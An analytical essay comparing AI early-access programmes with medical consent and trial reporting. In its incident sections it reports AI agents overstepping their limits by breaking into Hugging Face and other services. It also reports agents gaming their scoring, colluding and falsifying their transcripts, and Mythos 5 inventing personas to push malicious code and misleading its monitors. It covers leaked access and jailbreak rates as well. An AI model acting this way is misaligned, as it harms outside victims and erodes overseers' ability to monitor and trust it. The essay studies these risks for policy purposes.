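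Understanding is harder to establish in an organisation than in a patient, since the lawyer who signs the contract may know little about the model. Yet Millum and Bromwich report in *Informed Consent* that even people in medical research often have a poor grasp of the risks and of the experimental nature of their treatment. On the standard view this makes their consent invalid, though other philosophers think it is enough that the researchers gave them a fair chance to understand. Even on that view, a developer should not rely too heavily on a user clicking "accept". *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* recounts that after Facebook experimented on its users' News Feeds, critics disputed whether accepting the terms of service amounted to informed consent.

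An organisation has the capacity to consent if it employs people who can assess the model and have the authority to turn it down. A large bank has such people, but a small water company with one IT technician may not. The greater the danger, the more capacity valid consent requires. The developer could offer a company that lacks this capacity a weaker model, or pay for independent advice.

### Is consent voluntary when rivals already have the model?

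A developer does not coerce a bank by offering it a model, any more than researchers coerce volunteers by offering to pay them. Free usage credits could in theory distort the bank's judgement, but they are unlikely to have that effect on its risk committee. The more serious worry is that the bank has no real choice, because its rivals already have the model or attackers may soon have a similar one.

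The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same worry about a poor patient who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. The lack of a decent alternative cannot by itself make consent invalid. If it did, a rich patient whose only alternative was death could not validly consent to an unpleasant drug, and doctors would have to withhold it. Some philosophers therefore ask whether the offer itself takes options away. A robber who demands your money or your life removes the option of keeping both, whereas the developer gives the bank a new option.

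This defence is more awkward for a developer that helped to create the danger, for example by selling a similar model to careless customers. The encyclopedia considers American military doctors who amputated crushed limbs after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. They acted rightly if their patients agreed, even if American policy had contributed to the poor construction that led to the injuries. The bank's consent would likewise be valid, but it would not excuse the developer's part in creating the danger.

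Developers can also reduce the pressure to join. Researchers who give poor patients the drug whether or not they join the trial make the choice freer. Similarly, a developer could tell a company about any flaws its model has found in the company's software, whether or not the company joins the programme.

Employees usually have less freedom to refuse than their employer. Mollen asks how anyone can meaningfully opt out of an AI system being tested at their workplace. The company can end its contract, but that also becomes difficult once its security team has reorganised its work around the model.

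### Does a company's signature bind anyone else?

A company can put its own money, systems and trade secrets at risk, but it has much less power over the claims of the people it deals with.

An employer can tell its staff to use the model and, within the law, let the developer monitor their work accounts. If the model then exposes an engineer's private messages, the engineer still has grounds for complaint. A bank's customers give it their data so that it can run their accounts. Unless they also allowed it to share the data with an AI developer, the bank cannot waive their claim if the data leaks. Suppliers also have claims. Much of a bank's software may run on a supplier's servers, and only the supplier can permit a test attack on them.

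In medicine, one person can consent for another mainly when the patient lacks the capacity to decide. Most of the bank's customers are competent adults, and their interests may differ from the bank's.

### The objection from people who never agreed

Suppose the bank obtained flawless consent from its staff, customers and suppliers. That would still leave out everybody else whom the model could harm. In the sense that matters here, consent means agreeing that somebody may do something to *you*. If the bank agrees that a developer may expose strangers to danger, it has only expressed approval. The objection can therefore run as follows:

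1. People have a moral claim that others not put them at risk.
2. Consent gives up only the claim of the person who consents.
3. A developer that gives a participant a dangerous model puts bystanders at risk.
4. The bystanders have not consented.
5. Therefore the participant's consent does not permit the risk to bystanders, and the release needs some other justification.

The release may still be justified, but only on grounds other than the participant's consent.

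The developer cannot ask the bystanders for consent, because it does not know who they are. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, calls this the identification problem. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road near Tempe, Arizona. Uber could not have known who would cross that road, and neither the company nor the state had told the public about the test. The test cars could endanger only people on or near the roads they used, whereas a stolen AI model could harm people anywhere.

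A developer that cannot identify the people at risk cannot get their consent, and it also cannot let them withdraw, give extra protection to the vulnerable or easily compensate the injured. The European Union's AI Act requires informed consent for some real-world tests of high-risk AI systems, and Mollen expects testers to struggle to obtain it when they cannot tell who their subjects are.

### Everyday risks and the universal veto

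The first premise can be challenged, because we constantly put one another at risk. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm could be and still violate someone's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive through a town. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, agrees that an unqualified right against risk would have implausible consequences in a society that depends on technology.

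Requiring everyone's consent would be just as unworkable. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes the result as "a society of stalemates", in which people could veto each other's driving or coal fires. A single objector could block a technology however much it benefited everyone else.

These arguments refute an absolute right against risk, but the participant's consent still doesn't justify the risk to bystanders. Nobody thinks driving is acceptable because the driver has agreed to it. Hansson keeps a weaker version of the first premise, in which everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk but other considerations can override it. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, also holds that we may impose some risks only with consent and others without it. The objection works equally well with the weaker premise, because the developer must still show what overrides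 the bystanders' right.

### Small, shared and compensated risks

A developer might say that the risk to any one bystander is too small to matter. Hansson reports that proposed limits on the risk of death are usually 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and hardly ever above 1 in 10,000. He stresses that these are the levels people accept, which may not be the levels they should accept.

A limit on the risk to each person also doesn't account for an AI model's ability to harm many people at once. Suppose a release carried a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that would harm 100 million people. Each of them would face a tiny risk, but the expected number of victims would be 100, and the actual number would be either zero or 100 million.

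The developer might argue instead that the total benefits exceed the total risks. Hansson finds such comparisons most convincing when there are many similar events whose outcomes average out. For example, if compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year. With a single catastrophic attack, there are no similar events to average over.

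Totals also leave out who bears the risk. In one of Hansson's examples, a chemical factory has a gas leak. A repairman could fix it, but he would have a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, or about ten expected deaths. Sending the repairman would lead to fewer expected deaths, yet a reasonable person might refuse to send him because it would be so unfair to him. If he volunteered, much of the unfairness would disappear. In early access, however, most of the people at risk are in the neighbours' position, and a user who volunteers cannot consent for them.

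Hansson looks for a rule that neither adds up everyone's gains and losses nor gives everyone a veto. He builds it up in steps:

- If a risk only had to benefit *somebody*, a factory could poison its neighbours whenever its customers gained enough.
- If each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, I could object to every stranger's car, because strangers' driving does nothing for me.
- I do benefit from a system in which we may all drive. People can also exchange different risks, as when each of two towns puts up with a factory whose goods the other town uses.
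- The system must be fair as well. Otherwise it could leave all the dangerous work to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

His final rule is that we may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

A customer of a small bank without access to Mythos may still be safer overall after the release if the participants in Project Glasswing use the model to repair software that her bank also runs. She then has little reason to object. If they repair only their own systems, she bears part of the risk of misuse and gets nothing in return. Hansson's rule would permit the first arrangement and forbid the second, even if the participants had signed the same consent form in both.

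Compensation can correct some of the unfairness. McCarthy argues that, at least in some cases, people who impose a risk must compensate anyone it harms. But a duty to pay compensation does not make it permissible to impose the risk. For example, drivers may not drive along the pavement even if their insurance would cover any injuries.

### Would the bystanders have agreed?

Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency partly because the patient would probably have agreed. A developer could similarly claim that bystanders would have agreed to the risk, but the doctor's claim is much easier to defend because the treatment is for the patient's own good and nearly everybody wants to survive.

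Philosophers have asked what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk compares two answers. John Rawls thought people would choose the arrangement in which the worst position was as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the arrangement with the best average result.

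Harsanyi's and Rawls's accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about early access. Suppose everyone has a 3% chance of losing money to a cyberattack this year. Early access would cut that chance to 1% for 99% of people, but raise it to 10% for the other 1%, who use software that no participant repairs. People who reasoned as Harsanyi expected would agree to early access, because the average risk would fall to about 1.1% (0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10%). People who reasoned as Rawls expected would refuse, because the risk to the worst-off people would rise from 3% to 10%.

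Hansson objects that the conclusion of such arguments comes entirely from the rule for making decisions, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. Real bystanders also know something about their own position. Those who depend on the neglected software have a good reason to refuse, and it would be odd to tell them that they would have agreed if they had not known their position.

### Approval by democratic institutions

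Governments often impose risks without asking each person. A change to traffic rules can affect how many people die on the roads, and hardly anyone thinks every citizen must consent to it. Perhaps a public body could also approve the release of a risky model without each person's consent.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) develops this idea for new technology in general. He treats the introduction of a technology as a social experiment, because some of its effects become clear only when people use it. By then it may be too late to change much, a difficulty known as the control dilemma. He therefore recommends introducing technologies gradually and monitoring their effects, which is also the reasoning behind staged release.

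The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had earlier proposed obtaining informed consent from a group representing people with similar interests and exposure to the risk. Van de Poel objects that if the group must be unanimous, every member has a veto. If a majority is enough, the members who lost the vote have not consented, so it is doubtful whether the procedure still counts as informed consent.

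He replaces individual consent with a broader set of 16 conditions derived from codes of research ethics. One is approval by democratically legitimate bodies. Because a majority might vote to sacrifice a minority, other conditions require that the people affected can influence the experiment and withdraw from it, that vulnerable people receive extra protection, and that risks and benefits are distributed fairly. The experimenters must also compensate people for irreversible harm.

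The AI programmes of 2026 meet some of these conditions fairly well. Developers start with a limited group, monitor it and can end its access. The programmes do much worse on democratic approval, since the companies mostly choose the participants themselves. Bystanders also cannot opt out of being possible targets. These shortcomings do not settle whether the programmes are acceptable, because van de Poel does not intend the conditions as a checklist and allows stronger moral reasons to override them. Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* also notes that no institution has formally tested his approach, and some critics complain that the word "experiment" loses its meaning if it covers every new technology.

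Democratic approval is still the most promising reply to the objection, because it gives bystanders some influence over a risk they cannot refuse individually. Its main weakness is that software crosses borders. An American agency answers to American voters, but an attack with a stolen model could just as easily hit a hospital in Kenya. A principle in democratic theory holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in it, but *Affectedness-Proportional Multi-Criteria Participatory Decision-Making* notes that critics have long called this unworkable.

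*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) suggests other substitutes for individual consent when social researchers cannot obtain it. They can seek the consent of a community, publish a notice or ask an independent ethics board for a waiver. A notice is the easiest of these to extend across borders. It would let some people protect themselves but would not give them a say.

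### What the participant's consent still does

A bank's consent remains useful even when most of the harm would fall on others, partly because it makes monitoring legitimate. In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill describe consent as a way to set aside specific rights and obligations in a controlled manner. A bank can let the developer inspect its prompts for signs of misuse without also letting it train new models on the bank's code. The inspection protects bystanders who had no part in the agreement.

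The bank also takes on duties when it signs, such as guarding its logins. It would have had some duty to be careful anyway, but the contract defines that duty and lets the developer end access if the bank doesn't meet it.

A clear agreement also helps to establish who must answer for misuse. Before the Uber crash, the car's software failed to recognise the danger, the human monitor was distracted by a phone, and Uber had lower standards for its test drivers than other companies did. When responsibility is spread like this, each party can blame another, so van de Poel wants people to divide it clearly in advance. But the developer cannot sign away its own share. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, doctors remain responsible for their patients' health even after the patients have consented. A developer surely has at least as much responsibility to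 bystanders, who have not consented.

Consent therefore has a weaker role in early access than in medicine, where it permits the main risk. A user's consent to early access only helps the developer control the main risk, and permission for that risk has to come from somewhere else.

Medical consent also acts as a rough check on whether a risk is worth taking. Patients care about their own health, so few will agree to take a drug that looks too dangerous. A bank has much less reason to turn down a model that mainly endangers strangers. A developer with a long queue of willing participants therefore knows that they want the model, but not whether the risk to everyone else is acceptable.

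## How do AI harms reach people who never agreed?

A participant's consent cannot make it acceptable to endanger bystanders, so a developer has to know how harm could reach them and prevent it. An approved user might misuse the model, or someone might get in without approval. The model might attack outsiders during testing. Other developers might copy or match the capability. Harm can also start before the developer has given any outside user access.

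### An approved user misuses the model

Suppose a tester at a security firm with access to a restricted model uses it to break into a company that is not a client. The firm has passed every check, and the model refuses fewer of the tester's requests than it would refuse from an ordinary criminal. The developer might notice that the target is unusual, but only if it knows who the firm's clients are. The tester's main disadvantage is that the developer knows which firm the account belongs to and can help the police trace the attack.

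There is little evidence about how often this happens. The closest publicly reported case seems to be from April 2026, when a contractor's employee apparently helped unapproved people use Claude Mythos Preview, but nobody reported an attack. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because the programmes are less than a year old and victims usually cannot tell which model an attacker used.

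### Access leaks to people nobody approved

A handful of people began using Mythos Preview without permission on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. They belonged to a private chat group on Discord, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where Anthropic had put the model, with help from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

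The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group collected information about unreleased models and said it acted out of curiosity. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. When Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, the group had been using Mythos Preview for two weeks and still had access.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the group had got beyond that environment or affected its core systems. It cited a report, not an alert from its own monitoring, so it may well have been unaware of the group until Bloomberg asked.

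The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and no victims are known. But for two weeks, everyone whose software Mythos Preview could attack depended on the good intentions of people nobody had vetted. This could have happened even if Glasswing's partners had kept all their promises, because the group got in through a contractor.

David Lindner, a security executive at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people had access across the approved companies, and said each addition made a leak more likely. If, for illustration, each person independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with 40 people and 86% with 2,000 (1 − 0.999^2,000). A developer should therefore count the people with access, not just the organisations.

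Lindner also said that if a Discord group could get in, China must already have done so. That is speculation, because the group had an insider's help and its success does not show that anyone else had the same opportunity.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

Harm can also reach outsiders when everyone with access is honest. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards against dangerous cyber work to measure what the models could do, and had given them no direct internet access. Some of the agents (copies of a model that work on a task by themselves) got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face.

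The best account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an AI safety organisation that evaluates frontier models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

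Many of these agents had been given impossible exercises. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the exercises, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

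These findings have limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important without a note in the report. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they described as often unreliable.

Hugging Face was the main victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no sign of tampering with public models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the company's later findings that the agents spent about two and a half days in its systems, accessed five customer datasets and obtained permission to change code. Hugging Face found no altered software that had reached its users.

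The models also affected other outsiders. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used four accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the agents also exploited a weakness in code that a Modal Labs customer was running on the company's cloud platform.

Hugging Face noticed the attack well before OpenAI did. It cut off the attacking agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company found evidence that its own agents were to blame.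 It said so publicly on 21 July and later admitted that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

AI safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in the test, and OpenAI admitted it to Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes safeguards for approved defenders, only after the attack.

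### Mythos 5 targets a software project

A few days later, a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also endangered outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

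In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also tried to persuade other people to run harmful code. One person suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that some attempts failed narrowly, because people were careful and not because a technical barrier stopped the model. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. It later notified the affected users through the code-sharing site GitHub.

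AISI was much like a participant in early access. Anthropic trusted it with a model without the usual safeguards, and AISI accepted the risk to its own systems. No agent attacked those systems, and all 19 actions targeted people and organisations that had not agreed to anything.

AISI warned against generalising from a few events under unusual conditions. It also could not be sure when the model understood that its actions were real.

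The conditions were also less unusual for Project Glasswing participants than for the public. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic was then offering Mythos 5 only by invitation through the project, without the safety classifiers built into the public model, Fable 5.

### How common are these attacks?

Anthropic has found four similar incidents in tests of its own models. In each test, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise because the names were similar, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it concluded they were real. The remaining incident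 involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But participants with Red Team Access may tell it to do so, and a penetration tester could easily give it a target whose name resembles another company's. Anthropic also found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but its verification programme relaxes cyber safeguards for approved users.

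Newer models are not consistently safer. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they may behave differently on the real internet. But in September, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

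According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Nobody can calculate a rate from that number without knowing how many runs went well. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but all three came from exercises built by the same outside partner, so one recurring mistake may explain most of them.

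### Somebody else gets the same capability

Even if a developer guards its own model perfectly, other people may be able to get the same capability from another model. AISI tested leading open-weight models on cyber tasks and found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

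The promises Glasswing's partners made to Anthropic about Mythos do not bind someone who runs an open-weight model in another country. OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem in 2019, when several groups replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had published the full model.

AI may also make restricted biological models easier to copy. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity researchers used to separate two risks. Chatbots could give novices dangerous knowledge, while specialised biological models could help experts do more than before. Righetti and colleagues argue that coding agents could now help people modify or build harmful biological tools, and so get round the safeguards on existing ones. If a developer restricts its biological model, an outsider may still be able to build something similar with a general-purpose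 agent.

Developers of open-weight models can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI found that this worked well for protein models and had little effect on their other abilities, but that further training might undo it.

If a rival would have built its model anyway, an early-access programme did not cause the harm from that model, and bystanders may be safer because participants have already repaired some of their software. The developer running the programme is partly responsible if its release helped the rival, for instance because a participant passed on details of how the model works.

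### Harm starts before anyone is admitted

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this argument in January 2025. Companies crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, which makes sense because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while its developer is still training it or using it internally. METR describes three ways this could happen:

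- Thieves steal the model's weights, or the secrets needed to build a similar model.
- Employees misuse the model, perhaps for ideological reasons.
- The model pursues goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to other computers.

Testing a model just before release does little about any of these. METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and securing the weights before developing a stronger model. It compares developers to researchers studying dangerous pathogens, who must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their results.

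The Hugging Face attack supports and extends METR's argument. OpenAI intended the prototype that led the attack for internal research, not for release. METR had worried that tests before release would come too late to prevent harm, but here the test itself caused the harm. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a similar incident that month, in which another pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub before OpenAI paused it.

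METR objected that developers who work in secret put people at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent". Early access does not solve this problem, because choosing 50 careful organisations instead of millions of ordinary users can only reduce the risks that begin after that choice. Even a developer with no outside users has to protect the public from its own tests, its own staff and anyone who wants to steal the model.

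### How does this compare with an infection?

Volunteers in the British Covid-19 trial described earlier could also have harmed people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers knew whom they had infected and how the virus spread, and they isolated the volunteers until they could no longer infect others. AI developers seldom have all of this knowledge and control.

| Route | Can anyone identify the exposed? | Is there a quarantine? | Do people notice harm quickly? | Can exposure be ended? | Does an intelligent adversary seek it out? |
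|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection in a challenge trial | Mostly: volunteers, staff and close contacts | Yes, an isolation unit | Usually within days, through swabs and symptoms | Yes, after recovery | No |
| Approved user misuses the model | No, the user chooses the victim | Partly: safeguards and account limits | Only if a monitor or the victim spots it | Access can end, but stolen data stays stolen | Yes |
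| Access leaks | No | Only account security, which has already failed | Not with Mythos Preview, after two weeks | Yes, once the developer finds the leak | Yes |
| Model attacks outsiders | Usually only afterwards, from records | Yes, a test environment, if it is sealed | Three days at AISI, about a week at OpenAI, seven months in one Anthropic case | Yes, by stopping the model | The model can act like one |
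| Capability appears elsewhere | No | No | The first developer cannot monitor it | Not with open-weight models | Yes |
| Harm before release | No | Only the developer's own security | Outsiders may not know that the model exists | Internal use can stop, but stolen weights cannot be recalled | Yes, especially thieves |

The difference in the last column affects all the others. A respiratory virus spreads in the same few ways whatever the hospital does, so a sealed room that works today will probably work tomorrow. But when OpenAI's agents found one route blocked, they looked for another.

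Schons, a physician who has worked on clinical trials, makes a similar point in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*. Drug trials are designed to test safety, which means checking that a product does not cause harm when people use it, but not security, which means stopping people from using a product to harm others. Schons concludes that AI developers can learn a lot from medicine about detecting and managing adverse events, but must look elsewhere for ways to protect society from deliberate abuse.

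Thalidomide injured the babies of women who took it, so Schons goes too far in saying that drug development has little or no history of harming people other than customers. But nobody gave the drug to pregnant women in order to injure their babies, so the disaster was a failure of safety, not security.

Statistics from past use are less informative when there is an adversary. Researchers can expect serious adverse events to be about as common in a new challenge trial as in similar earlier ones, because published results don't change how volunteers' bodies react. But a year without a leak at 200 organisations is weaker evidence about the following year, because thieves can study the programme and target the organisation with the weakest security.

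Adversaries can also try again, so a developer cannot treat the success rate for a single request as the risk from a determined person. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). The actual chance may be lower, because account monitoring may catch the attacker before the tenth attempt and similar attempts are likely to fail for the same reason.

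### What a developer can do that a doctor cannot

One big advantage of hosted AI models over infections is that the developer can record what every user does and end access at once. Doctors could not end the British volunteers' infections at will and had to keep them for up to five extra days. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the first alert. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and ended its researchers' access to it.

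This is where restricted access most resembles good medical practice. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, argues that managed access makes illegitimate use less likely and provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. Oversight is particularly important for participants who are honest when admitted but become dishonest later, because no entry check could have caught them.

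Records can also reveal harm long after it happens, much as stored blood samples can reveal a late infection in someone with a transplanted pig organ. Anthropic found the January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other incident as serious.

Ending access does not undo what a user has already done with the model or delete the model itself. METR notes that a developer can stop outsiders from misusing a model by taking it offline, but that someone can still steal the weights as long as the developer keeps them.

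Records of an AI agent's activity help only if someone monitors them effectively. OpenAI had records of its agents' activity in July but did not realise for about a week that they had attacked Hugging Face. Unlike a virus in a blood sample, an AI agent may also tamper with the evidence. METR found that the agents in that attack had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified steps, all on a small scale.

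A monitor can fail even when the record is complete. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness by reading a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led them to misclassify the events as a simulation. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably in tests.

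## What must participants report, and who sees it?

A company testing an unapproved drug has at most seven days to tell the FDA about an unexpected death that the drug may have caused. A participant's duty to report that a restricted AI model has attacked the wrong organisation depends mainly on a contract with the developer.

### Seven days for a death, fifteen for other serious reactions

American drug rules define an adverse event broadly, as any medical problem that occurs while someone is using a drug, whether or not anyone blames the drug. Doctors who give patients an unapproved drug report these events to the company or other sponsor responsible for the study. The sponsor must then use the definitions in eCFR's *IND safety reporting* to pick out the events that need an urgent report. These events must be both serious and unexpected. Serious events include death, a hospital stay, lasting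 disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's safety brochure does not list it or lists only something milder. For example, the death of a patient's liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure mentions only hepatitis.

Finally, there must be some evidence that the drug caused the event. A single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare skin reaction strongly associated with drugs, can be enough. One heart attack in an elderly patient is very weak evidence, so the sponsor has to check whether heart attacks are more common among patients taking the drug than among similar patients who are not.

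The sponsor must report an event within 15 days of deciding that it qualifies. It must report a death or a life-threatening reaction within seven days of first receiving the information, so deliberating does not extend the deadline. The 15-day reports go to the FDA and to every doctor testing the drug for that sponsor. Sponsors must also report worrying results from animals, even if no patient has been hurt.

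A sponsor can file a report without admitting that its drug caused the harm, which removes one reason to keep quiet. The same rules on urgent reports apply to expanded access, and programmes that last a year or more also need annual reports.

### Data monitoring committees and public registers

In many trials, neither the doctors nor the sponsor may see how the treated and untreated groups compare until the end, because knowing could bias how they run the trial. They might therefore not notice that more people are dying in the treated group, so a data monitoring committee reviews the results as they come in. Its members take no part in running the trial and should have no significant financial ties to the sponsor apart from their fee. According to FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the committee usually recommends continuing as planned, but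 it can also recommend changing, suspending or stopping the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision.

The FDA requires a committee only for certain emergency research in which some participants have not consented, but it strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness.

Most American drug trials beyond phase 1 must also appear on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. A listing tells outsiders that the trial exists, which makes it harder for a sponsor to hide a bad result, but it does not mean that the government has evaluated the trial. AI early-access programmes have no common register, so outsiders have to estimate how many there are from company announcements.

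### What regulators learn from expanded access

Doctors use expanded access to treat patients, but regulators sometimes use the resulting data to decide whether to approve a drug. *Generating Evidence from Expanded Access Use of Rare Disease Medicines* counts 49 approvals up to 2018 in which American or European regulators relied at least partly on such data. Almost two thirds were for treatments with a special status for rare diseases, where it is hard to recruit enough people for a trial. For cholic acid, which treats rare disorders of bile production, all the evidence came from two expanded access programmes with 63 and 22 patients. More often the data supplement a trial. For a radioactive treatment for certain tumours, regulators considered a randomised trial of 229 people and data from 558 patients who had received the drug through compassionate use.

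Such evidence is usually weak because it has no comparison group. The patients may also be sicker than those in trials, have other illnesses and take other drugs. If one of them dies, it can be very hard to tell why. The FDA therefore does not intend to refuse a drug solely because of an adverse event during expanded access, and knows of no case in which such information has prevented an approval. In a very small number of cases, the information has contributed to the safety warnings on an approved drug's label.

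The data also vary with what each company chooses to collect. Sarp, Reichenbach and Aliu (2022), in *An approach to data collection in compassionate use/managed access*, found no common framework and described one developed by their employer, Novartis. Under it, doctors report some facts about the patient at the start and more when they request a new supply of the drug. AI developers could copy this with little effort by asking participants what went wrong whenever they renew their access.

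Regulators learn less under the Right to Try route. The *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018) replaces the usual safety reports with an annual summary of the doses supplied, the patients treated, the uses and any known serious adverse events. The FDA may not let a bad outcome delay or count against the drug's approval unless the company asks it to consider the outcome or a senior official decides in writing that the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety.

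This rule protects companies from being punished for helping a dying patient. A similar rule for AI would be much harder to defend, because a participant's model can harm a stranger who gets nothing from the release. The developer should at least take that harm into account before admitting more participants.

### What participants must tell the developer

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* imposes a reporting duty that is stricter than the FDA's in one respect. An organisation must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has used its access without permission or for an unapproved purpose. It must also tell OpenAI if the information in its application changes.

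The duty clearly covers a stolen login or a dishonest employee. It less clearly covers a model that goes after outsiders whom an honest user never meant to target, as Mythos 5 did at AISI. That kind of event matters more for learning about the model.

The addendum also gives participants a reason not to report misuse. If an employee misuses the access and a victim sues OpenAI, the participant must cover the cost, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. OpenAI can also suspend the participant's access without a refund. These terms encourage organisations to prevent misuse, but one that discovers misuse may have to choose between breaking its contract by staying silent and handing over evidence that could cost it a lot of money. OpenAI could adopt the medical rule that a report is not an admission, and promise not to suspend participants merely for reporting honestly.

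### Why developers want to keep the logs

A developer that does not trust participants to report everything can check its own records of their use, unless it has agreed to zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this arrangement as a promise not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. The promise appeals to businesses with confidential data. Automated safeguards can still check each request as it arrives, but they cannot compare it with earlier requests.

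Some misuse is visible only when requests are compared with one another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each refusal looks like a success for the safeguards until someone sees them together. An espionage campaign may consist of many small tasks that look harmless on their own, and a thief using a stolen login may stand out only because the account has never been used for that kind of work.

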